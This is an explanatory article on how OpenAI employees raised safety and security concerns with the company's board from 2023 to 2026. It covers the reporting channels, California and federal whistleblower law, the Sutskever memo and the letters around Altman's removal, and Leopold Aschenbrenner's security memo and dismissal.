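# How OpenAI employees have raised safety and security concerns with the company's board

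## Who at OpenAI could receive a safety concern, and what the law protected

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a non-profit research organisation. It later created a for-profit subsidiary, which the non-profit's board of directors controlled. The directors' role was unusual in the technology industry because they could remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, and their duty was to the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) benefits all of humanity. Between November 2023 and October 2026, some OpenAI employees tried to raise safety or security concerns with the directors or with authorities outside the company. They used private memos, open letters and complaints to regulators, and from April 2024 they also had an anonymous reporting line.

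Most of the directors work elsewhere. When OpenAI reorganised its board's safety committee in September 2024, the new chair, Zico Kolter, ran a department at Carnegie Mellon University, and another member, Adam D'Angelo, ran the question-and-answer site Quora. Such directors learn about unreleased models mainly from managers. OpenAI formalised this arrangement in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), under which company leadership would brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. The committee would also have "regular engagement" with representatives of the safety and security teams, though OpenAI did not explain who would choose those representatives.

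Suppose a researcher on a testing team thinks the team had too little time to test, or that the summary for the directors leaves out a bad result. She would normally tell her manager first, but the manager may have written the summary. If the manager disagrees with her, the directors may never learn that she objected, so she needs a way to reach them without going through management.

There is a reasonable case for some filtering of concerns before they reach the board. Researchers often disagree about safety, many of the disagreements depend on technical context that an outside director lacks, and a board that received all of them would soon stop reading them. So the dispute is mostly about who decides which concerns get through.

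### The people and bodies who could hear a concern

The January 2026 revision of OpenAI's whistleblowing rules, the Raising Concerns Policy, gives examples of places to report misconduct: managers, human resources, the legal department, the Compliance team, a security investigations team and the Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports at any hour (OpenAI, 2026). The first three are part of the company's management, and the examples include no board member.

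Legal is an awkward recipient because a company's lawyers represent the company. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that advises employees of AI companies, made this one of its main criticisms of OpenAI's 2024 policy. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) credits OpenAI with since moving the coordinating role to Compliance. But AIWI found Compliance's independence from Legal, HR and the executives "ambiguous" because OpenAI had published no governance details that would settle it. Compliance runs the Integrity Line, which OpenAI opened in April 2024, so even an anonymous report goes first to company staff.

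The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) is an internal group that advises OpenAI's leadership, not an independent body. OpenAI created it in December 2023 in the first version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for testing models for severe risks and deciding on safeguards. Under that design, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Edge Singapore, a technical team would report to SAG every month and SAG would send recommendations to Altman and the board; Altman and his leadership team would decide on releases, and the board could reverse their decisions. The second version, from April 2025, describes SAG as a cross-functional group of "OpenAI leaders", so a researcher who takes a concern to SAG is taking it to senior colleagues. Leadership may approve or reject SAG's recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

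Two committees belong to the board itself. According to OpenAI's announcement of its revised policy (2026), the Audit Committee may hear of "certain issues" after staff have begun to handle them. Company staff decide which cases reach the committee. The announcement gives no founding date for either the committee or Compliance.

OpenAI (2024) announced the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on 28 May 2024. Four directors led it: Bret Taylor as chair, D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. Five senior employees also sat on it, including the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness, safety systems and security. The retired general Paul Nakasone joined in June, and Kolter joined both the board and the committee on 8 August (OpenAI, 2024). At first, the SSC could only make recommendations to the full board, and its first task was a 90-day review of the company's safeguards. It was a poor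 place for an employee to take doubts about management, because the chief executive and the heads of the relevant departments were members.

On 16 September 2024, OpenAI turned the SSC into what it called an independent board oversight committee, with Kolter as chair and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as members. Altman left the committee, as *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024) reported, and the five employees were no longer listed as members. The committee also gained the power to delay a model's release until safety concerns are resolved, which OpenAI (2025) restated before the Paris AI summit the following February. Its information still came largely from management. By 2026 the policy named the SSC as a possible recipient of an employee's safety concern, but Compliance, working with subject experts, decides whether to send it there.

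An employee can also write to a director without anyone's permission, and the letter arrives unfiltered. But employees usually sign such letters, and directors have no set procedure for handling them.

Before OpenAI restructured in October 2025, "the board" meant the non-profit's board. Since then there have been two boards, one for the OpenAI Foundation, which is the non-profit, and one for OpenAI Group PBC, the public benefit corporation that the Foundation controls. The SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board and oversees both organisations, as the OpenAI Foundation explained in September 2026 when the alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined it. Fortune (2025) reported that regulators in California and Delaware had made Kolter's oversight a key part of their agreements to the restructuring.

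### What a channel has to do

Four properties matter more than the list of recipients in judging whether a channel works, and a channel can have one without the others.

- Does it reach directors without a manager's consent? A letter to a director does. A report to Compliance reaches them only if someone forwards it.
- Does it hide the sender? An anonymous line can conceal a name, but the content may give the author away if only six people saw the test result in question.
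- Must anyone answer? Without a duty to reply, the sender can't tell a considered rejection from a message that nobody read.
- Is the sender protected afterwards? This can mean a promise from the company or a right that a court will enforce, and the difference is large.

Anonymity protects the sender but makes it harder for a director to ask follow-up questions or judge how much the sender knows. The Integrity Line reduces this problem by letting Compliance exchange messages with anonymous senders. A signed memo from a respected researcher will probably influence a board more, but it gives the researcher no anonymity.

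### What the law protected in 2023 and 2024

Most American employees work at will by default. In California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, either side may end a job that has no specified term by giving notice to the other (Justia, *California Labor Code Section 2922*, 2024). *Employment at Will* (McDonald, 2017) explains to employers that this presumption lets a company dismiss someone with or without cause. An employee who thinks he was fired for making a report therefore has to find an exception to the rule. A company policy against retaliation may not provide one. AIWI warns that such policies create enforceable rights only if they do so explicitly, and that the at-will disclaimers in ordinary employment contracts typically preserve management's discretion.

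California's general whistleblower statute is an important exception, and in one respect a generous one. Under section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which Justia's *California Labor Code Section 1102.5* (2021) gives as it stood from January 2021, an employer may not retaliate against an employee for disclosing a suspected violation of law to any of three kinds of recipient:

- a government or law enforcement agency;
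- a person with authority over the employee;
- another employee with authority to investigate or correct the violation.

Internal reports therefore count. The employee needs only reasonable cause for the belief, even if it turns out to be wrong. The protection also covers someone whose employer believes they have made a disclosure or are about to. The section doesn't mention directors, but a director is presumably a "person with authority over the employee".

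Section 1102.5 protects employees who report violations of statutes, rules or regulations. A whistleblower notice that CSUDH, a California state university, gives its staff also lists unsafe conditions or practices, but only "with reference to employee safety or health". Reporting a danger to the public is therefore not protected unless it also involves a violation.

The gap between what is dangerous and what is illegal is wide for AI. In 2023 or 2024, a researcher might have believed that a new model would give a novice real help in making a biological weapon, and that the company was about to release it with weak safeguards. It was hard to name an American statute that such a release would break, so a researcher who raised this concern might not have been reporting a violation of law, however serious the danger.

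A good lawyer could try to argue that the danger involved a violation of the law. If the company had told investors that it tested its models thoroughly and it hadn't, that might be a securities violation. If officers of a charity had abandoned its purpose, they might have breached their fiduciary duty (their legal obligation to serve the organisation's purposes). Such arguments are not frivolous, and the "reasonable cause" standard helps them. But a machine-learning researcher would have to work out a legal theory before writing a memo, and the theory may have little to do with what worries the researcher.

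Federal securities law also gave less protection to employees who reported concerns only inside their company, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers* (2018). Paul Somers, a vice president at Digital Realty, reported possible securities violations to senior management, and the company then fired him, according to MTSU's *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers*. He had not gone to the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). He sued under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Compared with the older Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, Dodd-Frank lets whistleblowers go straight to federal court, gives them longer to sue, and allows them to recover double back pay with interest, according to Vanatko's *Supreme Court Interprets Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections* (2018).

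Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who provides information about a securities violation "to the Commission", which Somers hadn't done. But its ban on retaliation also covers disclosures protected by Sarbanes-Oxley, which include internal reports. Somers argued that this provision protected him. The Court ruled against him 9–0, according to SCOTUSblog's *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers*, because an explicit definition controls the meaning of the word. The justices held that the reference to Sarbanes-Oxley still protects people whom a company punishes for reporting internally, provided they have also reported to the SEC. They thought such people were common. SEC data showed that about 80% of those who received its whistleblower awards in 2016 had reported internally first.

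*Digital Realty* concerns only Dodd-Frank's protection for people who report securities violations, and it left section 1102.5 and Sarbanes-Oxley unchanged. Sarbanes-Oxley was a weak fallback for OpenAI's staff, however, because it applies chiefly to companies with publicly traded securities and OpenAI was privately held in 2023 and 2024. If an employee told only the directors that he believed the company was misleading its investors about safety, and the company then dismissed him, he would have had no claim under Dodd-Frank. He would have been in a stronger position if he had gone to the SEC first. Vanatko notes that commentators predicted the ruling would push employees towards regulators and away from internal channels. A separate SEC rule, 21F-17, forbids companies to impede reports to the SEC, and it became relevant to OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024.

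AIWI also suggests that reporting internally may raise the risk of retaliation. It cites research by Kohn and colleagues, who found that the employee had reported internally in more than nine out of ten retaliation cases against companies under the federal whistleblower statutes. This figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the SEC's data suggest that most whistleblowers start inside the company. If so, most retaliation cases will involve internal reports even if those reports are no riskier than others. The figure does show that reporting internally doesn't guarantee protection from retaliation.

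The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act was still not law in January 2026, according to AIWI. California had partly filled the gap in legal protection with SB 53, signed in 2025, which protects certain reports about catastrophic risks posed by large AI developers.

Section 1102.5 does not apply to an employer's action against an employee who violates the confidentiality of trade secrets. A company can thus accept that an employee raised a concern but maintain that it dismissed the employee for mishandling information. The reason for the dismissal therefore matters as much as the route the concern took. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. OpenAI again cited the handling of sensitive information when it dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, according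 to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

| Date | Case or change of rules |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | Staff messages to the directors around the attempt to remove Altman |
| April 2024 | Dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner, author of a memo on security |
| May to July 2024 | Dispute over exit agreements, and a complaint to the SEC |
| June 2024 | The "Right to Warn" open letter |
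| October 2024 | OpenAI publishes its Raising Concerns Policy |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 |
| January 2026 | OpenAI revises the policy |
| October 2026 | Open letter from three dismissed safety researchers |

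## Staff messages to the directors in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's non-profit removed Altman as chief executive. It said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Four directors made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, who was also OpenAI's chief scientist, and the three who did not work there, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. On 21 November the board agreed to rehire him.

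Court testimony and press reports describe four messages from staff or former staff to the directors around November 2023: a private memo, a letter about a research result, an anonymous letter about Altman's conduct, and a letter that nearly the whole company signed. The memo and the widely signed letter reached the directors, but the other two probably didn't, and the letter about the research result may never have existed.

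### Sutskever's memo and Murati's screenshots

Most of the public detail about the memo comes from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused the company of betraying its non-profit mission. Several of the people involved testified under oath. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

In a deposition on 1 October 2025, Sutskever confirmed that he had sent D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley a 52-page memo, and that he accused Altman on its first page of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He sent it using a form of disappearing email because he worried that it would leak. He said he had not sent it to Altman because Altman "would just find a way to make" the discussions with the independent directors "disappear". He also sent the board a similar memo about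 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

Altman and Brockman were both directors at the time, so an employee's complaint about either man would have reached him if it was addressed to the whole board. Sutskever therefore had to choose which directors to contact.

The directors had also asked for the memo. Sutskever said in his deposition that he first talked to the independent directors about Altman, and that D'Angelo, or perhaps all three, then asked him for supporting screenshots. According to Reuters' *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year*, he testified at trial in May 2026 that he had prepared the document at the board's request, after gathering evidence for about a year. He also said in the deposition that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year but had not thought it feasible while most of the board was friendly with Altman. That changed after several directors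 left.

Sutskever was a director who wanted Altman removed as chief executive, but he waited to speak until he thought his fellow directors would listen. He said he had not talked to Toner or McCauley often in 2023 before he brought up Altman's management with Toner, and that he saw McCauley at the office about as often as the board met. Employees who are not on the board would find it much harder to judge when to speak.

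Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was closer to an ordinary employee than Sutskever because she had no seat on the board. Sutskever testified that most or all of his screenshots came from her. The Verge reported that by some accounts she also gave him records of text messages and allegations about Altman's time at Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator he once ran. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an account by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, which says Murati also approached directors herself. Toner, Murati and Sutskever then began to document what Altman did.

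Because Sutskever's memo included material from Murati, he was often repeating things he had not seen. OpenAI's lawyer pressed him on this. Murati was his only source for claims about how Altman and Brockman left earlier jobs, and in one case she was relaying a conversation with another colleague. He said it "didn't occur to" him to check these claims with the people concerned. The memo suggested that the directors talk to several named employees, but he did not know whether they had. He told the lawyer that second-hand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation".

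I think the secrecy explains part of this, since anyone Sutskever or the directors consulted could have told Altman. But Sutskever also said that the process was rushed, and he blamed the board's inexperience.

Whether the memo counts as a safety concern is debatable. One section dealt with the deployment safety board, an internal body, separate from the board of directors, that reviewed new models before release. Sutskever alleged that Altman had lied to Murati about what Jason Kwon, an OpenAI lawyer, thought about that review. Murati seems to have described the same episode in her testimony. Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* that, according to Murati, Altman wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said "no".

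The memo's allegation about a safety procedure was serious, but its evidence was thin. Sutskever conceded that he didn't know whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to. Murati told the court that her issues with Altman were "very much around management", according to Financial Express' *‘My concern with Sam was…’*. Toner said the directors' reasons were a pattern of behaviour related to Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight, Fortune (2026) reported.

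I think the memo concerned safety only indirectly, since nobody has testified that it warned of a dangerous model. It warned that the chief executive's word was unreliable, which mattered for safety because outside directors depended on it. In Hagey's account, for example, Altman told the board that a safety committee OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, and Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

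The distinction also affects protection under section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code. Misleading one's own executives is not in itself illegal, so an ordinary employee who had sent the same memo would have needed to identify a legal violation in it to be protected.

We can't infer much about the risk to such an employee from either sender's later career. Sutskever lost his board seat when Altman returned and resigned in May 2024. He said in the deposition that he left because he had a new vision that suited a new company. He kept his stake in OpenAI, which he valued at about $7 billion in May 2026, according to Reuters. Murati stayed on as a senior executive until late 2024. A section of the memo alleged "subtle retaliation" against her after she gave feedback, but that allegation also came from her, and Sutskever had not spoken to the colleague he named as present at the relevant meetings.

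### The reported letter about Q*

The second message, if it was sent, would be a much clearer case of researchers warning directors about AI risk. Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023), citing two unnamed people, reported that several staff researchers had written to the board about a discovery they said could threaten humanity. The sources described the letter as one item in a longer list of grievances that led to Altman's removal, which also included commercialising advances before understanding the consequences.

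The report linked the letter to a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"). One source said the new model could solve certain math problems at the level of grade-school students, and that this made researchers optimistic about its future. Reuters had not seen the letter and could not verify the model's abilities. The sources did not specify the safety concerns in the letter, and the staff who supposedly wrote it did not reply to requests for comment.

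One of Reuters' sources also said that OpenAI had acknowledged both Q* and a letter to the board in an internal message to staff, which looked like partial confirmation from the company. An OpenAI spokesperson disputed that account, telling The Verge that Murati had told employees what the media reports were about without commenting on whether they were accurate (*A recent openai breakthrough on the path to agi*, 2023).

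Other outlets soon published denials:

- One unnamed source told The Verge that no such letter had reached the directors, and that progress in research had nothing to do with the firing.
- Casey Newton wrote in Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet* that the board had received no such letter and no formal communication about Q* at all.
- Two people familiar with the board's thinking told The Messenger that no letter arrived, and that it was not clear anyone had written one, according to AllSides' *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023).

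These denials also came from unnamed people, and the same one or two people may have spoken to all three outlets. But there is better evidence on whether Q* caused the firing. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that Toner, speaking on the record in May 2024, disputed the idea that a technical advance had frightened the directors. The law firm that later reviewed the episode also found that neither product safety nor the pace of development had led to the decision. I'm fairly confident that the directors did not act because of a letter about Q*.

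I'm less sure that nobody wrote a letter. Platformer noted a separate report by The Information that Q* had worried some staff, who thought the company lacked proper safeguards to commercialise it. Researchers might have drafted a letter about this and not sent it, or sent it only to Sutskever, who was both OpenAI's chief scientist and a director. This is speculation, but it would reconcile the two sets of sources. The letter's existence, authors, contents and recipients are all unconfirmed.

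In an August 2024 letter to Altman, Senator Warren's office (2024) cited the Reuters report and stated as fact that the board had removed him partly because of "concerns over commercializing advances before understanding the consequences". OpenAI had published the law firm's contrary finding five months earlier.

### The anonymous letter attributed to former employees

On Tuesday 21 November, the day the board agreed to rehire Altman, Musk posted a link to a letter on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Gizmodo described the letter as "supposedly" the work of former OpenAI employees. The anonymous letter alleged "a disturbing pattern of deceit and manipulation" by Altman and Brockman. Musk commented that the concerns seemed worth investigating.

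The Sociable reprinted the requests to the board. The authors asked the directors to widen an investigation planned by Emmett Shear, the interim chief executive, so that it covered Altman's conduct since August 2018. They also asked the board to publicly invite private statements from people who had resigned, been dismissed or gone on medical leave during OpenAI's move towards a for-profit model, and to protect the identities of those who responded. In support, they claimed that about half of the staff had left between January 2018 and July 2020.

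According to Platformer, the board never received this letter either. Newton thought it was notably short on specifics. Nobody has publicly established who wrote it, whether the writers had worked at OpenAI, or whether the attrition figure is right. Musk promoted the letter, but that is weak evidence for its claims, given his long dispute with Altman.

Still, if the people who posted the unsigned letter online were real former employees, their requests were sensible. They wanted a confidential way to give evidence to the directors, which OpenAI did not then offer. The public letter was a poor substitute because the directors could not question its writers or tell a former employee from an impostor, and most of those directors were about to leave the board.

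### The letter that nearly everyone signed

The staff's open letter was easier for the directors to assess because it carried names, made a clear demand, and threatened that the signatories would leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, unless Altman returned. By mid-afternoon on Monday 20 November, more than 95% of employees had signed, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*. Later accounts give somewhat different totals, such as over 700 out of about 770 in a Bloomberg report carried by the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 in *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026).

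The threat was credible because Microsoft had proposed to hire Altman, Brockman and other OpenAI employees in a new subsidiary. If most employees had left, the directors would have controlled an organisation with few staff. Sutskever recalled executives telling the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. He said Toner replied that it would be consistent. A non-profit board can coherently hold that view, but the board gave way within days.

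Besides the letter, the directors faced an ultimatum from Murati and other executives. According to Hagey, the executives gave them 30 minutes in a meeting to explain the firing or resign, and said the executive team would otherwise quit. The directors did win some concessions. Altman's side had first demanded that all of them resign, according to Platformer, but D'Angelo stayed, the departing directors had a say in choosing new ones, and the new board would commission an independent investigation.

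The signatories won because they could do enormous damage to the company by leaving together. Acting together seems to help employees get the board's attention, but those with safety concerns mostly lack that leverage. Everyone at OpenAI knew that Altman had gone and could form an opinion about it, whereas only six people might know about a worrying test result on an unreleased model. They couldn't ask 700 colleagues to sign a letter about it without spreading confidential information, and the company could survive if all six left.

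Readers also can't tell from the letter what the staff thought about safety, since it was about who should run the company. Signing it doesn't prove that someone trusted Altman, because Sutskever and Murati both signed after supplying much of the case against him. Sutskever called his signature a "Hail Mary" to stop the company from being destroyed, according to Mint's *Ilya Sutskever makes bombshell revelation on OpenAI-Anthropic merger*. Murati testified that OpenAI had faced a "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Both could have believed that Altman was dishonest and that removing him this way would wreck the company.

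Keeping the memo secret probably made the revolt worse. The directors gave the staff almost no explanation for their decision, so employees had to judge it without seeing the evidence behind it. A full explanation would have revealed the memo and where its screenshots came from, which may or may not be why the directors kept quiet. Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

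### The review of March 2024 and the promised hotline

On 8 December 2023, a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what happened. The firm interviewed dozens of people, including Sutskever, and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024.

WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust between Altman and the previous directors had led to his removal. According to the summary, the directors were not acting on worries about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, the speed of its work, its finances or what it had told investors. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that they had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever's later testimony that little had been checked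 is consistent with this criticism.

WilmerHale examined issues that people had brought to the previous board's attention, but the summary doesn't list them. It mentions neither the Q* letter nor the Sutskever memo. The memo certainly existed, so the omission of the letter doesn't show that there was no letter. The finding on safety is about the directors' motives, so employees may still have raised safety concerns that the directors did not act on.

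Along with the findings, the board announced that Altman would return as a director and that Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo would join the board. It adopted new governance guidelines, strengthened the conflict-of-interest policy and created additional board committees. It also promised a whistleblower hotline, "an anonymous reporting resource for all OpenAI employees and contractors".

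Unlike Sutskever and Murati, a junior researcher might not know a director, and a hotline of this kind would give them a way to report. But the announcement did not say who would receive the reports, whether any would go to the directors, or what would happen if a report was about the chief executive, who was now a director again. It mentioned neither protection against retaliation nor AI safety as a subject for reports.

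The hotline became the Integrity Line. In July 2024, OpenAI told a group of senators that it had introduced the line in March, but it later gave the date as April. The March date may refer to the announcement. In the August letter, Senator Warren's office asked how many reports the line had received, how many had reached the board, and whether OpenAI had disciplined any employees who made them.

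## Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo and his dismissal

Leopold Aschenbrenner was a researcher in his early twenties who had joined OpenAI in 2023. His case is a better guide to what happened when an ordinary employee wrote to the directors than those of Sutskever, who sat on the board, and Murati, who was the chief technology officer. Aschenbrenner worked on the superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, which studied how people could control AI systems far smarter than themselves. In 2023 he sent some of the non-profit's directors a memo about OpenAI's security. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, and he and the company disagree about whether the memo was a reason.

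Most of the detail comes from an interview with Aschenbrenner that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *Leopold Aschenbrenner* in June 2024. Patel introduced him as a friend, and nobody from OpenAI took part. Aschenbrenner gave few exact dates, and he is the only source for several of the events.

| When | What happened | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | He writes the security memo and shows it to colleagues and some leaders | Aschenbrenner |
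| A few weeks later | A "major security incident" occurs, and he sends the memo to a couple of directors | Aschenbrenner; the New York Times also reported that he sent it to the board |
| Days later | Leaders object, directors question them about security, and human resources (HR) warns him | Aschenbrenner |
| Around September 2023 | He shares a brainstorming paper with three outside researchers | Aschenbrenner, who says OpenAI called this a leak |
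| November 2023 | He does not sign the staff letter demanding Altman's return | Aschenbrenner |
| About April 2024 | A lawyer questions him, and OpenAI searches his files | Aschenbrenner |
| April 2024 | OpenAI dismisses him | Both sides |
| July 2024 | OpenAI denies that his concerns led to the dismissal | OpenAI |

The September date is an estimate based on Aschenbrenner's statement that he wrote the brainstorming paper a couple of months after OpenAI announced the superalignment team in July 2023. He did not say whether the paper came before or after the memo.

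### What the memo was about

Aschenbrenner told Patel he thought OpenAI's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. He estimated that the computing cluster behind GPT-4 cost roughly $500 million and expected the largest clusters to cost hundreds of billions by 2028. Algorithmic secrets are the methods that make training work, and a spy could learn them from a chat message or a slide without access to the systems that hold the weights.

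Neither he nor OpenAI seems to have published the memo, so its detailed argument is unknown, but the interview gives some idea of why he was worried. He expected models to match the smartest experts by 2027 or 2028, and he thought superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, would be "absolutely decisive for national power". He was especially concerned about the Chinese Communist Party. On these assumptions, a rival state could gain the most important military and economic technology of the century by stealing it.

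Many people in the industry thought the danger was more distant. A July 2024 New York Times article, reprinted in The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), found little evidence that the AI of the time was a significant risk to national security. Studies by OpenAI, Anthropic and others had concluded that it was not much more dangerous than a search engine. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said that the theft of her company's latest technology would probably not do great harm to society. OpenAI's head of security, Matt Knight, said the company had begun investing in security years before ChatGPT.

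These points don't really address Aschenbrenner's worry, which was about the models of a few years later. Defences against a foreign intelligence service take a long time to build, so a company that waits until its models are worth stealing may start too late. But the points help explain why a manager could have disagreed with him in good faith about how much to spend in 2023.

It made sense for directors to know about the problem, because most of the board's powers over safety depend on OpenAI being the only party that holds its models. They could remove the chief executive or overrule a decision to release a model, but they could not recall a stolen copy, and a thief would have no obligation to keep OpenAI's safeguards.

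Security also costs money that managers may prefer to spend on something else. Aschenbrenner said leaders told him security was their top priority but did not prioritise it when basic measures required serious resources or trade-offs. If he was right, the directors could not have relied on management's briefings to find this out.

### The incident that prompted him to go to the board

Aschenbrenner first showed the memo to a few colleagues and a couple of leaders, who he said mostly found it helpful. A security incident a few weeks later led him to send it to board members as well. He did not describe the incident.

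The New York Times article revealed a breach that many readers took to be the one Aschenbrenner meant. Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and houses its models. Executives told staff at a meeting in April 2023 and also informed the board (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*). They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not tell the FBI, and thought the hacker was acting privately, not for another state.

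The Times reported that Aschenbrenner sent his memo to the board after this breach and alluded to the breach on a podcast. Other outlets connected the breach to the memo more firmly than the Times had. Fortune (2024), for example, wrote that the breach "led" him to send it.

It is not confirmed that he meant this incident, and the dates fit badly. By his account, the incident followed his memo within weeks. But Patel said in the interview that the superalignment team had just started when Aschenbrenner joined it, and Aschenbrenner did not dispute this. OpenAI announced that team three months after the April meeting. Aschenbrenner also told Patel that when he was dismissed he was just short of his equity "cliff", the date when a new employee's shares begin to vest, customarily a year after joining. Both details suggest that he joined no earlier than around the time executives told staff about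 the forum breach, so he could hardly have written a memo about OpenAI's security weeks before the breach.

Patel's transcript also has a footnote at this point, correcting an earlier link because the linked item "was not the major security incident Leopold was referring to". Someone had therefore already matched his words to the wrong event. The footnote does not identify the linked item, so it can't by itself rule out the forum breach as the incident he meant.

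He most likely meant a different incident, which OpenAI has not made public. He may instead have misremembered the order of events, or the Times may have had information that it did not print. If he did mean the forum breach, executives had already told the directors about it, and the memo would have added an employee's opinion that the company's defences were still too weak.

### The directors' questions and the HR warning

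Aschenbrenner said he shared the memo with "a couple of board members" but did not name them or say whether this was before or after the upheaval of November 2023, in which most of the directors left. Sutskever helped lead Aschenbrenner's team and was a director until then, so Aschenbrenner may have had easier access to the board than most researchers. Nobody has said publicly that Sutskever was one of the recipients.

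Directors probably received his concerns. The evidence includes Aschenbrenner's own account, the Times report, and Goldman's (2025) summary of OpenAI's position in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*, which describes the concerns as ones he had raised internally, "including to the board".

Aschenbrenner told Patel that "apparently, the board hassled leadership about security." The word "apparently" suggests that he heard this from someone else. He did not say what the directors asked, what answers they got, or whether OpenAI changed its security as a result.

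Aschenbrenner said it was clear to him within days that OpenAI's leaders were very unhappy that he had shared the memo with the board. He said he then received an official HR warning for doing so, and that the HR employee told him it was racist and unconstructive to worry about CCP espionage.

On Aschenbrenner's account, the accusation of racism is hard to defend. States steal technology, and in June 2024 Microsoft's president testified to Congress about Chinese hackers who had used his company's systems to attack federal networks. But a memo about espionage could raise a personnel problem if its author suggested treating colleagues differently because of where they came from. The Times noted that federal and California law forbid OpenAI to bar people from jobs because of their nationality. There is no public evidence that Aschenbrenner suggested such treatment, but without the text of the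 memo, outsiders can't tell whether HR was reacting to something in it or looking for a reason to object.

Aschenbrenner admitted that he "probably wasn't at my most diplomatic". A current OpenAI researcher told Goldman that he was willing to annoy his superiors "to a degree I found alarming", and a former employee called him "a bit abrasive". Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was at OpenAI at the same time, remembered him more favourably. Aaronson's proposal for marking text written by ChatGPT had languished until Aschenbrenner took responsibility for pushing it. The same temperament could explain both Aschenbrenner's decision to write to the board and the irritation that followed.

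OpenAI's best defence of the warning is that Aschenbrenner had gone outside the chain of command. Patel raised this in the interview and allowed that there "might be a point there". Managers in most companies would be annoyed if a junior employee took a dispute to directors, and they could reasonably say that directors can't run the company by answering individual memos. The argument is weaker here because Aschenbrenner had already tried the normal route by showing the memo to leaders. It was also the directors' job to oversee the leaders who objected, and to judge whether OpenAI was serving its mission.

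### The brainstorming paper

When OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner, it gave staff a different reason. The Information, citing one person with knowledge of the situation, first reported the dismissal in April 2024 and said he had allegedly leaked information. It was not clear then what he was alleged to have leaked.

Aschenbrenner said the alleged leak was a brainstorming paper on the preparedness, safety and security measures that OpenAI would need on the way to AGI. By his account, he spent about a day writing it and then asked three outside researchers for feedback. The paper was separate from the security memo. He said that people at OpenAI shared safety ideas with outside researchers "all the time".

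He also said that before sharing the paper he checked it for sensitive material and removed a reference to a future computing cluster. The paper linked to internal slides, but he said the link did not work for outsiders. He shared it as a Google Doc from his OpenAI account, which someone trying to hide a leak would not normally do.

He said that when he pressed OpenAI to name the confidential information, it pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028 and not setting timelines for preparedness. He argued that OpenAI had already published a four-year planning horizon when it announced the superalignment team. The announcement was made in 2023, so readers could have worked out the 2027 date. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* accepted this defence, though it traced the horizon to a "Preparedness document" instead of the superalignment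 announcement.

The defence is good but incomplete. OpenAI had publicly given itself four years to solve a research problem, but an internal statement that it was planning for AGI by a certain date, or a remark that it had set no timelines for preparedness, could reveal more than that to outsiders. The remark might have embarrassed the company even if it was useless to competitors. Whether the remark was confidential depends on the paper's wording and OpenAI's rules at the time, neither of which is public.

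He also said OpenAI accused him of being "unforthcoming" because he did not at first remember who had received the paper. He attributed this to the paper being more than six months old and having seemed unimportant. OpenAI also objected to how he discussed policy outside the company. It cited his conversations with outside researchers, including someone at a think tank, about his view that governments would take over AGI development. It also cited a private message to a colleague.

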